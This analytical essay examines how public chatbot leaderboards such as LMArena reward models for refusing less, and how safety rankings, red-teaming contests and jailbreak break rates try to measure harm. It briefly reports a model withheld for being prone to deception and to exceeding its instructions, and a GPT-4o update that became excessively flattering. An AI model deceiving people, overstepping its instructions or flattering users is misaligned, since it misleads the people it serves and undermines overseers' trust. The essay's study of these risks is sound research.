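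*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about 2 million battles and 243 models. It found that some companies tested several unreleased versions of a model on the arena under disguised names, then published only the score of the version they chose. Before releasing Llama 4 in spring 2025, Meta tested 27 versions on the main arena and 16 more on the arena for images. Google tested 10 on the main arena.

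Companies may have motives besides rank, since private testing also gives them free feedback from real people. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with these companies on the arena, but the count of private versions doesn't depend on their interpretation. A company that tests 27 private versions clearly wants to know what arena voters like.

The lead also changed hands quickly in November 2024. An experimental Gemini model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model on the 20th and another Gemini model on the 21st. Singh and colleagues argue that Google couldn't have developed a new model in a week and must have been testing several in parallel.

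In October 2026, Arena was still adding models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba to its leaderboards, according to its changelog. This is weaker evidence of motive, because a model's presence on a leaderboard doesn't show how much its developer cares about the result.

### What does private testing select for?

Singh and colleagues object to private testing mainly because it rewards luck. If a company tests many equally good versions and publishes the best score, that score will usually be too high. They simulated the effect, but their paper reports its size inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

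LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks as new votes come in. This seems to be the better estimate of the effect of luck, since it uses the arena's rating method and a stated number of votes.

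For refusals, however, real differences between versions matter more than luck. LMArena argues that private testing helps developers find their best models, and that any large gain must come from a real improvement. But the arena measures improvement by votes, and a model can win more votes by refusing less.

Suppose a developer tests two versions of a model that differ only in their refusal rates, which are 5 percentage points apart. The earlier estimate was a loss of about 2.4 rating points for each percentage point of ethical refusals, so the more cautious version should rate about 12 points lower. With 3,000 votes for each version, the standard error of the difference is about 9 points, so a developer who picks the higher score would choose the less cautious version about nine times in ten. If the refusal rates differed by only 1 percentage point, the developer would choose it about six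 times in ten.

The developer could do this without looking at refusals. But in practice, versions differ in many ways at once, and refusals will often matter less than formatting or accuracy. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of their own Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models in between. They hadn't designed the two to differ in refusals, and some of the gap may be noise, since two identical copies of a smaller model scored 17 points apart.

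### Training for the arena

A developer can also train directly on arena data. Companies that run their own models receive every prompt the arena sends to them, and Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the arena's data. Old prompts are useful because visitors repeat them, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

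To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model that differed only in how much of their training data came from arena battles. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult arena prompts, using GPT-4o to judge each copy's answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Arena share of training data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
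|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge fell slightly, so the training seems to have helped mainly with arena-style prompts. LMArena objects that this was not the arena, because a language model judged the answers instead of human voters. This difference is particularly important for refusals because, in Pasch's comparison, GPT-4o penalized ethical refusals much less than human voters did. Training a model to score well with GPT-4o would therefore discourage refusals less than training it to win human votes. Singh and colleagues' experiment shows that a developer can adapt a model to the arena's prompts, but it doesn't show how this affects refusals.

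The best documented case of a company tuning a model for the arena is Llama 4 Maverick. Meta submitted an experimental version that differed from the one it released. In April 2025, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that it was updating its own policies. Shortly afterward, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in a podcast interview that it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version that could be near the top. The programmer Simon Willison quotes both statements on his blog, in *25 posts tagged "chatbot-arena"*.

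Zuckerberg also called many such benchmarks easy to game and said that Meta would rely mainly on how people used its own products. He had an obvious reason to play down the leaderboard, since the released version ranked lower. But if he was right that the released model had no such tuning, the effort to win votes did not affect Meta's users. A rule that the version on the arena must match the public one would prevent this kind of gaming. It would also require a developer who wants a higher rank to change the model that everyone uses.

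It isn't clear that Meta's tuning affected refusals. When LMArena corrected its ratings for tone and emojis, the experimental Maverick fell noticeably, which suggests that Meta gained votes at least partly through style. That would be a sensible strategy, because style affects nearly every battle and refusals affect few.

### What can a model learn from arena votes?

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) studied what a model would learn about refusals from training on arena votes. They used two public sets of battles, one of which includes votes from 2025, so some of their data is newer than Pasch's. But they don't report the two sets separately, so the result can't show whether voters' attitudes have changed.

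Instead of choosing traits in advance, they let a program find them:

1. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks data into a few recognizable parts, described these differences with 32 features, about four of them active in any one battle.
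3. A language model put each feature into words, and another checked the description against new battles.
4. A regression estimated how much each feature changed the chance of winning between answers of equal length.

The regression excluded ties and questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding. Of all the features, refusing had the largest effect on votes, at −31 percentage points. Avoiding sexual content had an effect of −14 points, and the effect remained in battles without an explicit refusal. Voters therefore seem to favor sexual content itself, not only because the alternative is a refusal.

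The 31 points are the difference in answer A's win rate between battles in which A refuses more and battles in which answer B does. If the effect is the same for both sides, the answer that refuses more wins about 35% of the time and its opponent 65%. In Pasch's data, ethical refusals won only 14% of decisive votes. The two results are compatible because Movva and colleagues' feature is broader than refusal. It was active in 16% of battles, but a language model found an explicit refusal in only 8.8%.

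Movva and colleagues then read some of the battles in which the feature was strongest. In these, one model had typically been right to refuse a toxic request, while the other had often produced unsafe content. Voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer, so the votes against refusals include many against useful ones.

To see how these votes affect training, Movva and colleagues used them to train a small reward model. It was right on only 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where random guessing would get 25%, which means it had learned to prefer unsafe answers. They then reversed the votes in the 1,000 battles where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model. Its accuracy on the safety questions rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss on the other parts of the test.

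The "+37%" gain in the paper's summary is in percentage points. Accuracy rose about fivefold in relative terms, but the corrected model was still wrong more than half the time. Reversing votes on refusals is also likely to make the model prefer refusals of *harmless* requests, and the other parts of the test, such as math and instruction following, wouldn't show whether this had happened.

This is the most direct evidence that arena votes can remove useful refusals, but it concerns a reward model, not a chat model that people use. However, Movva and colleagues cite Ivison and colleagues (2024), who found that training on arena preferences made models less safe. The *RSI Arena* experiment weakly supports the same conclusion, since only one of its ten assistants became much more willing to help with harmful requests after receiving votes.

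Developers can also combine arena votes with other data. In Anthropic's older helpfulness and harmlessness data, answers that engaged with violent or illegal requests won 14 percentage points less often. The two datasets conflict on refusals, so how often a model trained on both refused would depend on the mixture. A developer who wants to keep useful refusals could reverse or remove the worst votes, as Movva and colleagues did. That would fix the training data, but the finished model would still lose votes for refusing once it was on the arena.

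They also recalculated the ratings of 30 models with votes reversed in this way. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and passed Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick dropped five places, and 16 models moved by at least 50 points. The recalculation shows how the ranking might look if voters had rewarded those refusals, and it suggests that the top models differed considerably in how they handled such prompts. It doesn't measure how much refusing had lowered each model's rating, because reversing a vote turns a loss into a win, whereas an ordinary answer would have won only about half the time.

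### What have developers said and done?

Developers have openly tried to reduce refusals since at least 2024. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March of that year, it said that earlier Claude models had often refused unnecessarily because they misunderstood the context. According to the model card, Claude 3 Opus refused about 9% of safe *XSTest* prompts, down from about 35% for Claude 2.1. A month later, Meta said that improvements in training had substantially reduced false refusals in Llama 3. In February 2025, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 45% fewer unnecessary refusals than its predecessor. That April, Meta reported that refusals on debated political and social topics had fallen from 7% with Llama 3.3 to under 2% with Llama 4.

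None of these announcements gave arena rank as the reason. Anthropic described needless refusals as a failure of understanding, and Meta presented the Llama 4 change as part of its work on political bias. Companies might not admit to trying to win arena votes, and Meta did promote the experimental version's arena score in its Llama 4 announcement. But their stated reasons are plausible and would apply even if no arena existed.

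Companies choose their own tests and predecessors for such comparisons, so outside measurements are more useful. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system that, every two weeks, asks models to repeat text from Wikipedia pages on the same 421 social and political topics and records which requests they refuse. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9% across models, and GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost all topics.

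But some refusals became more common. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing substantially more text about Israel. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing text about abortion medication, around the time Texas legislators passed a bill allowing lawsuits against people who mail it. Dai and colleagues don't claim to know the causes, but a desire for arena votes seems unlikely to explain either change.

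This test covers only a small part of what arena visitors ask. Repeating an encyclopedia article is nearly always harmless, so Dai and colleagues mostly measured over-refusal. A model could pass their test and still help someone write a phishing email. There seems to be no comparable public record of how often models refused *harmful* requests over the same years, so it is hard to tell whether useful refusals have been disappearing too.

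### Fewer mistakes or more harm?

A developer can reduce refusals by making the model better at recognizing harmless requests, or by making it more willing to answer harmful ones. Both changes can raise the model's arena score by the same amount. Suppose again that 5% of prompts are harmful, and that a model refuses 4% of the harmless prompts and 90% of the harmful ones.

| Change | Drop in prompts refused | Approximate rating gain |
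|---|---|---|
| Refuse 1% of harmless prompts instead of 4% | 0.95 × 3 = 2.9 percentage points | 7 points |
| Refuse 30% of harmful prompts instead of 90% | 0.05 × 60 = 3.0 percentage points | 7 points |

The first change makes the model better for everyone, while the second raises the share of harmful requests it answers from 10% to 70%. Both improve its rank by the same amount, so a developer who watched only the leaderboard couldn't tell them apart.

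Developers' own safety tests suggest that some reductions in refusals were improvements. OpenAI's safe-completion training made answers more helpful and left safety about the same on average, although the model did slightly worse on malicious requests. Models from 2026 still refuse most plainly harmful prompts. In the test by Li and colleagues, 16 models fully complied with only 17% of them. Three years of arena rankings have evidently not ended useful refusals, though the models might have complied with fewer harmful prompts without the rankings.

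Needless and useful refusals are hard to separate completely. *OR-Bench* found that models that refused a larger share of toxic prompts generally refused a larger share of harmless ones too. A developer under pressure to cut needless refusals, from leaderboards or elsewhere, may therefore lose some useful ones by accident.

### Other reasons to refuse less

Customers give developers an obvious reason to make models refuse less. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, 15% of respondents named needless refusals and similar restrictions as their biggest frustration with chat models. Kireyev's *RAW* study found that refusals made users of several models less likely to write again, which matters to any company that wants to keep its users. Developers can also cite better scores on public tests of over-refusal, such as *XSTest* and *OR-Bench*, without mentioning the arena.

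Political pressure is another possible reason for developers to reduce refusals. Dai and colleagues note that OpenAI changed its policies in February 2025 to emphasize "intellectual freedom", shortly after the US presidency changed hands. That July, the Trump administration announced that the federal government would contract only for models that were "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral". Political pressure can also increase refusals, as with China's requirement that AI output reflect "core socialist values".

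These causes should affect models' behavior in somewhat different ways. Political pressure should mainly change answers on political topics, which fits what Meta reported for Llama 4. Pressure from arena votes should reduce refusals more for the requests that voters most dislike seeing refused, such as sexual role-play. GPT-5's lower refusal rate across almost all of Dai and colleagues' topics fits a general effort to refuse less, which any of these causes could explain.

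In Kireyev and Vitorino's model of arena votes, weaker open-source models compete by refusing fewer risky prompts. They would lose that advantage if a regulator required every model to follow the same moderation policy, and the market could become more concentrated. A developer therefore loses some users by being stricter than its rivals, but would lose fewer if they all had to be equally strict.

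Their results also suggest that the pressure is limited, since proprietary models keep larger market shares despite refusing more. But those shares come from a model fitted to arena votes. Arena visitors don't pay or choose which models they get, so real customers may respond differently.

User approval can change a model even without a leaderboard. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because it had made the model excessively flattering and agreeable. The company later said the update had added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept the flattery in check. Trials with a small number of users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was off.

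The episode is not evidence that developers cut refusals for arena rank, because those ratings came from OpenAI's own product and the problem was flattery. It does make the mechanism more believable, because a modest amount of user approval in training had an effect that the company didn't intend and didn't catch in time. Users noticed the flattery quickly, but if an update had made the model more willing to help with fraud, the people who asked for that help would have had no reason to complain.

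### Two decisions that went the other way

In 2026, two leading developers accepted safety tradeoffs that a company concerned only with rank would have avoided. One of them, Anthropic, released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers even though it expected them to catch some harmless requests. The model still did very well with voters, with the highest score shown (1,506) in an undated 2026 listing of Arena's text leaderboard, one point ahead of Claude Opus 4.6.

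A model with a strict safeguard can therefore still rank at the top, at least if it is very capable. But this case is only a mild test of the pressure to refuse less, because a weaker model can answer the requests that the classifiers catch. By the earlier estimate, this fallback would lower Fable 5's rating by about 5 points, compared with 12 for refusing the same prompts. A developer with a less capable model, or without a second model to fall back on, would risk losing more.

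OpenAI gave up more when it decided in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model did poorly on alignment tests, and that it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task.

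An arena voter would rarely notice deception or overstepping in a short chat, so GPT-6.1 Astra might well have ranked highly. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that people expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help. OpenAI's decision to cancel the model shows that a developer will sometimes put its own safety tests ahead of a likely success with users. The decision is weak evidence about refusals, since the model's faults didn't include a willingness to answer harmful requests. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, so it could hold back the new model and still have a recent one to offer. Jackson gives the company credit for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it.

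## How have public rankings tried to measure safety?

Several public rankings have tried to measure the harm that arena votes miss. Some invite the public to attack models, a practice known as red-teaming, and count how often the attacks succeed. Others ask visitors to vote for the safer answer, and some give every model the same tests without involving the public. Most of the published results come from attack contests and fixed tests, with far fewer from safety votes.

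### Attacking a model as a game

In 2024, LMSYS and a community of jailbreakers launched RedTeam Arena, a site where people try to get models to break their restrictions. In its first game, Bad Words, the player wins by getting a model to say a particular "bad word". Players don't vote on the result, because anyone can see whether the model said the word.

The launch post, LMSYS's *RedTeam Arena*, explains the scoring. Each round counts as a game between a player and a pair made up of a model and a prompt. If the player's rating is p, the model's is m and the prompt's is q, then

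P(player wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[p − (m + q)]))

This is the arena's formula with the opponent's strength split into two parts. A high m means that the model is hard to persuade, and a high q means that the prompt makes the round hard whichever model is playing. After each round, all three ratings move by

step size × (result − predicted chance of a player win)

where the result is 1 if the player won and 0 otherwise. The player's rating rises by this amount, and the other two fall by it. Suppose p is 1.0, m is 0.6 and q is 0.2, so the player has a 55% chance. With a step size of 0.1, a win raises the player's rating by 0.045 and lowers the model's and the prompt's by 0.045 each. If the player loses, the ratings move 0.055 the other way.

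LMSYS calls this method "Extended Elo". It rates models and prompts separately, so 20 models and 50 prompts need only 70 ratings. Ordinary Elo could treat each pairing of a model and a prompt as a separate opponent, but that would require 1,000 ratings and far more rounds. Extended Elo assumes that a given prompt makes the game harder by the same amount for every model. If one model swears freely but never says a slur, while another treats both alike, the formula can't represent the difference.

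The post also counts a forfeit as a win for the player, which is probably a slip, since it would reward giving up.

LMSYS did not present the low-rated models as less safe, writing that easily persuaded models are "not worse" but more controllable, which can be good or bad depending on the use. That is reasonable for this game, because a rude word does little harm and some users, such as novelists, may want one. But the ratings measure resistance to persuasion rather than harmlessness, so a model that refused everything would come first. Thousands of people were playing when LMSYS published the post, and it planned to release the data after a short delay. It is unclear how long the game stayed active.

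### Voting for the safer answer

Lighthouz AI's *Chatbot Guardrails Arena* kept the arena's side-by-side format but asked visitors to vote for the more secure chatbot. Visitors talk to two customer service chatbots from an invented bank, each with an anonymous model and anonymous guardrails (software that screens inputs or outputs). They try to get past the privacy guardrails before voting.

Asking visitors to play the attacker removes a conflict of interest found in ordinary battles, where someone who wants to get into a flatmate's phone has a reason to vote against a refusal. A visitor pretending to rob a bank's customers has no use for the stolen details and knows to vote for whichever chatbot kept them secret. Judging is also fairly easy, because a leaked account number is visible on the screen.

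However, a chatbot that refused to share any information would also win these votes, even if it turned away customers asking about their own accounts. Each contestant combines a model with guardrails, so a win doesn't show which of the two protected the information. The same problem arises with Claude Fable 5 and its classifiers on the main arena.

In the Safety Arena of *Libra-Leaderboard* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), visitors instead rate two anonymous answers for both helpfulness and safety, then choose one model to continue with. They can write their own prompts or apply one of 12 ready-made modifications that make a prompt harder to handle safely. With two ratings, visitors can record that a refusal was safe but useless, which they couldn't do with a single vote.

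The site also offers tutorials about safety risks and an AI tool that helps visitors analyze the answers. These could help people notice harm they would otherwise miss, but could also make their ratings less independent. In Pasch's comparison, AI judges favored ethical refusals much more than human voters did, so the AI tool might lead visitors to favor them more too.

Li and colleagues intended the ratings to count toward their main leaderboard, but left them out of the first release because the arena had just opened and had too little data. No later results from the arena seem to have been published, so it is unknown whether visitors would have rated refusals more generously when asked about safety separately.

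Separate verdicts are at least practical on a larger scale. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) collected between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons for each of 22 demographic groups. Participants sent every message to two anonymous models at once, for at least three turns, then chose a winner or a tie on each of five dimensions. But they picked their own topics, so most conversations probably contained nothing unsafe to judge. Comparing safety requires harmful prompts, so the other projects have people play attackers.

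### Combining safety with capability

Without its arena, Libra-Leaderboard ranked models by fixed tests alone. The first release covered 26 models from 14 organizations. The safety tests used 57 datasets of four kinds: openly risky requests, disguised ones, conflicting instructions, and harmless requests that an oversensitive model might refuse. Some tests used software to look for particular text in the answer, and others used a language model to grade it.

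Li and colleagues then combined safety with capability, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

overall score = 1 − √( ((1 − safety)² + (1 − capability)²) / 2 )

The formula measures how far a model is from being perfect at both. The models in the table are invented.

| Model | Safety | Capability | Simple average | Libra score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Capable but unsafe | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
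| Refuses everything | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

A simple average ranks the first two models equally, but the Libra score puts the balanced one well ahead. The model that refuses everything comes last even if it is given full marks for safety. Its real safety score would be lower, because some of the safety tests penalize over-refusal.

Under this formula, developers also gain the most by improving the weaker of their model's capability and safety. If a model scores 0.9 on capability and 0.6 on safety, a small gain in safety raises the overall score four times as much as an equal gain in capability. In an arena, improving safety raises a model's rating only if voters notice the improvement and like it.

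The top-ranked model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, did well on most safety tasks but poorly on one that tests whether a model can be tricked into revealing its prompt. Commercial models were generally safer than open ones, and some models were oversensitive to harmless requests. Models from the same developer tended to have similar strengths and weaknesses. Li and colleagues suggest that training data may matter more than size, though a developer's models also share its methods and content rules.

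Many of the tests were too easy to be of much use. Average scores ranged from 0.31 on the hardest task to 0.99 on the easiest, and about a third of the tasks had averages above 0.9. Li and colleagues planned to draw a new sample every quarter and publish the old one, to keep developers from training on the tests. This would prevent some cheating, but the easy tests would stay easy because the new samples would come from the same datasets.

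### Rankings without votes

A fixed test gives every model the same requests, but developers often chose different tests. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a review that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used on leading models by March 2024. *HELM Safety* itself ranked 24 models on the same five benchmarks, which covered violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception.

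HELM Safety has reached version 1.17.0, which includes 81 models. Stanford AIMS Lab uses responses from that version on its page for *XSTest*, the part of the ranking that checks for over-refusal. The lab now marks *XSTest* as saturated, meaning that models do so well that the test no longer separates them clearly. A live arena is less likely to have this problem, since visitors keep bringing new prompts and the competing models improve too.

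On December 1, 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis launched a ranking of this kind, the Artificial Analysis Safety Index. (In the similarly named *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, experts grade eight companies rather than individual models.) Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes five evaluations. Four are public tests, including a version of *OR-Bench*, and the company developed the fifth to check whether models still refuse when users disguise their requests or pressure the model.

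The index scores how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones about the same type of harm. A request to write malware might have a harmless counterpart about how antivirus software works. A model can't do well just by refusing everything about hacking. Artificial Analysis takes a weighted mean of the two percentages, with more weight on refusals because the harms are so serious. If refusals hypothetically had 70% of the weight, a model that refused everything would score 70 and one that answered everything would score 30.

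This first version covers harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, including offensive hacking, self-harm, child abuse and weapons such as chemical and biological ones. Artificial Analysis deliberately left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right response is a matter of judgment. It also left out data privacy, where the right response depends heavily on context.

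This makes the grading more reliable, because nobody has to guess what the user intends. It also excludes most of the refusals that arena voters object to. Most of the refused prompts in Pasch's data weren't flagged as harmful, and the request about the flatmate's phone is a privacy question. A model could rank first on this index and still handle such requests badly, by refusing too many or too few.

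Industry partners identified the harms that concerned them most, and some of those partners, such as NVIDIA and Microsoft, develop models themselves. The choice of harms therefore reflects what companies worry about when they buy or build AI products, though this is no reason to doubt the individual scores.

### Who did the refusing?

A refusal can come from the model or from the provider, whose software may block a request before the model answers. Artificial Analysis reports these two kinds of refusal separately. The distinction matters because, for its index, Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' services, with any safeguards those include, but runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on local computers without a separate safety classifier.

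Suppose a proprietary model and an open model each refuse 80% of harmful requests, and the proprietary model's provider blocks half of the rest. The proprietary model then scores 90% for refusals and the open one 80%, although the models themselves are equally cautious.

This is the right comparison for simulating a motivated attacker, which is Artificial Analysis's aim. An attacker can download an open model and run it without the classifier, but can't switch off a provider's filter. For a company that plans to run an open model behind its own filter, the overall score is too pessimistic, and the model's own refusals are more informative.

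The research group FAR.AI also tests models together with their safeguards, but measures how much it costs to defeat them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) reports how much an attacker would have to spend to make each of four models reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The cost was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. A cost in dollars is easier to interpret than an index score because readers can compare it with what an attacker could afford. However, it doesn't measure over-refusal, so a model that refused to help with chemistry homework could score just as well as one that helped.

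### What crowds can find and what tests can compare

The longest-running public contests come from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful capabilities. Its first contest, in September and October 2024, offered $40,000 in prizes and drew 631 participants, who made about 100,000 attempts on 25 models. The company then opened a permanent arena. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, Gray Swan has held 19 challenges, including the first. Together they tested 147 models and paid out over $1 million.

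Participants attack models without knowing which ones they are, and each model's score is its break rate, the share of attempts that succeed. In the challenge of November 16 to 27, 2026, break rates among 24 models ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If every attempt on a model had the same independent chance of success, 100 attempts would break GPT-6.1 Terra about 26% of the time and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL almost certainly. Real attempts don't fit that assumption, because people learn from their failures and some are far better at breaking models than others.

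Unlike Extended Elo, the break rate also doesn't correct for who is attacking. If the best participants finish the easy models quickly and spend the rest of their time on the hard ones, the hard models face stronger attackers, and their lead looks smaller than it is.

A model can have a low average break rate and still offer no resistance to an expert. In a contest that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute, the top five participants each recorded exactly 924 different breaks and were ranked by speed. The tie suggests that they had broken everything that could be broken. The contest also gave prizes for reporting over-refusals, making it one of the few attempts to have a crowd look for both kinds of mistake.

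NIST, the US standards agency, sees such contests as a way to learn about real attackers, who keep looking for new methods and adapt them to a particular target. A fixed test can't adapt. But contests are a poor way to compare models released months apart, because the participants, their methods and the tasks all change.

Gray Swan collects attacks through its contests, and its researchers build benchmarks that they run on new models. They keep the questions private so that developers can't train on them. In November 2026, attacks seeking help with chemical weapons succeeded on a single attempt 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9% and 6.2%.

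People have thus been most useful as attackers, and as judges of obvious failures such as a forbidden word or a leaked account number. Public rankings have mostly used fixed tests to give every model the same requests and to check whether it still answers harmless ones. Neither method adequately covers requests like the one about the flatmate's phone. Such requests depend too much on context for the Artificial Analysis index, and a contest to break models gives nobody a reason to ask whether a particular refusal was fair.

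## Could a preference ranking include harmlessness, and should it?

Arena could also try to account for harm in its own ranking by correcting the ratings for refusals, asking voters a second question about harm, mixing in a score from safety tests, or listing only models that pass such a test. Correcting for refusals doesn't require anyone to decide which requests are harmful, so it doesn't measure harmlessness. The other three options leave that decision to the voters or to whoever sets the tests.

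People disagree about whether Arena should account for harmlessness. There is a good case for publishing a harm score beside the preference rank, and a weaker one for merging the two into a single default number.

### Correcting for refusals

Style control already removes the effect of length and formatting from the ratings, and the same method would work for refusals. Let rA be 1 if model A refuses and 0 if it doesn't, and let rB be the same for model B. With ratings a and b on the natural-logarithm scale, the formula becomes

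P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[a − b + g × (rA − rB)]))

The program would estimate g, the effect of refusing, along with the ratings. Suppose refusals win 10% of the decisive votes against answers from equally rated models. Then

g = ln(0.10 / 0.90) ≈ −2.2

which is about 380 points on the leaderboard's scale. When A refuses and B answers, the formula now expects A to win only 10% of the time, so A's rating doesn't fall if that is what happens. If both refuse, the term is zero.

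The formula does not depend on the prompt. Suppose two equally good models each refuse 5% of prompts, one declining only harmful requests and the other only harmless ones. By the earlier estimate, each would lose about 12 points, and the correction would restore those points to both. The first would score higher only if voters were already more lenient toward its refusals.

The correction would also be easy to exploit. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of winning if it answers a hard legal question. The formula sets the expected win rate at 50% against an equal opponent, so answering tends to lower the model's rating. If the model refuses, its expected and actual win rates are both 10%, so its rating stays about the same. A developer would therefore gain by having the model refuse questions it answers badly. A model that refused everything would end up with about the same rating as its average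 opponent.

Arena could use separate terms for harmful and harmless prompts and correct only for the first, so that over-refusals still count against a model. Someone would then have to label the prompts, and the correction still wouldn't penalize dangerous answers. If B gives instructions for getting into a flatmate's phone and beats A's refusal 90% of the time, as the formula predicts, neither model's rating changes.

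The data requirements are modest, since Arena would only need to detect refusals, preferably with something better than keywords. Arena has also added similar terms before. In May 2026, it corrected for voters' bias toward the answer on the left and toward models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation, both in battles that began as direct chats. Neither bias reflects the quality of an answer, whereas a vote against a refusal often does, as when a model won't explain how to stop a frozen program. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang), the post that introduced style control, acknowledges that deciding what to correct for is partly a matter of interpretation.

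### Asking voters about harm

Arena could instead keep the usual vote, add a question such as "Which answer is more likely to hurt someone?", and publish a second ranking based on the replies. A visitor could then prefer the phone instructions and still mark them as more harmful.

Many people asked to compare two models' safety in ordinary conversations would have little to judge. Participants in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* called a tie 65% of the time on "trust, ethics and safety", compared with 10% when choosing an overall winner. At those rates, a safety ranking would need about 2.6 times as many battles as an overall ranking to collect the same number of decisive verdicts. The high tie rate is more likely due to the type of conversation, since over 70% were requests for information, than to the models having become equally safe.

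An arena would have the same problem. If 5% of its prompts are harmful, it would need 20,000 battles to get 1,000 verdicts on harmful prompts, even if every visitor answers the second question and never declares a tie.

Expert judges offer a more favorable test. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analyzed a medical arena where clinicians choose between two anonymous answers and also score each one from −2 to +2 on criteria that include harmlessness. In about 5,200 comparisons with the necessary scores, the clinicians' votes and harmlessness scores lined up as follows:

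| The clinician preferred | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|
| The answer they scored as safer | 54% |
| One of two answers they scored as equally safe | 42% |
| The answer they scored as more harmful | 4% |

Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety, mainly because so many votes carry no information about safety and because some popular models had high failure rates. Clinicians scored 18.0% of the answers from the most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, as harmful, compared with 7.2% for the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the models faced different cases, so these rates don't show which model is safer. When clinicians gave two answers different harmlessness scores, they preferred the one they scored as safer about 93% of the time, though some may have adjusted their scores to match their votes.

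Arena visitors probably wouldn't be as consistent as the clinicians, who were trained to spot a dangerous answer and had reason to protect the person at risk, usually a patient. A visitor who wants to read a flatmate's messages has a reason to click "equally safe". Developers could also make an answer *look* safer by putting a warning above the same instructions.

Arena could have other people answer the harm question, which would remove the visitor's conflict of interest. But it would have to recruit those people and show them prompts that visitors may have thought only the models would read.

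### Mixing in a safety score

A third design combines each model's preference score with a score from separate safety tests:

overall score = (1 − w) × preference + w × safety

Here w is the weight on safety. The table applies the formula to three invented models, with both scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Weight on safety | Eager (preference 90, safety 40) | Steady (preference 75, safety 70) | Strict (preference 50, safety 95) | Leader |
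|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 75 | 50 | Eager |
| 25% | 77.5 | 73.8 | 61.3 | Eager |
| 40% | 70 | 73 | 68 | Steady |
| 60% | 60 | 72 | 77 | Strict |

Eager leads when the weight on harmlessness is below one third, Steady leads between one third and one half, and Strict leads above one half. Raising the weight to 60% reverses the original order without any change to the models.

The effect of the weight also depends on how hard the safety tests are. Suppose easier tests gave the same models safety scores of 80, 90 and 98. At a weight of 40%, Eager would return to first place with 86, ahead of Steady with 81. An operator could therefore announce a large weight on safety while votes still almost entirely determined the ranking.

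Even with equal weights, the order depends on the formula. Li and colleagues, who built Libra-Leaderboard, compared three ways of combining two scores. A simple average gives Steady and Strict the same score, 72.5. A root mean square, which squares the scores before averaging them and then takes the square root, puts Strict first because it favors a very high score on either measure. Their Libra score puts Steady first.

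Arena already has a ranking of this type for factual accuracy. It labeled over 2 million claims from about 170,000 battles and gives factuality a default weight of 25%. Arena says this weight makes it practically impossible for a model to rank first if it gets its facts wrong, or if it is accurate but otherwise unhelpful. In the example, Eager would keep its place even if safety had a 25% weight, so a weight that works for factuality might do very little for safety.

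Harm is also harder to label than factuality. According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*, a claim counts as factual if credible online sources support it, but such sources can't confirm whether a visitor who asks how to unlock a phone owns it. Whoever writes the safety tests has to decide which requests a model should refuse, and someone also has to decide how much the tests count toward the ranking.

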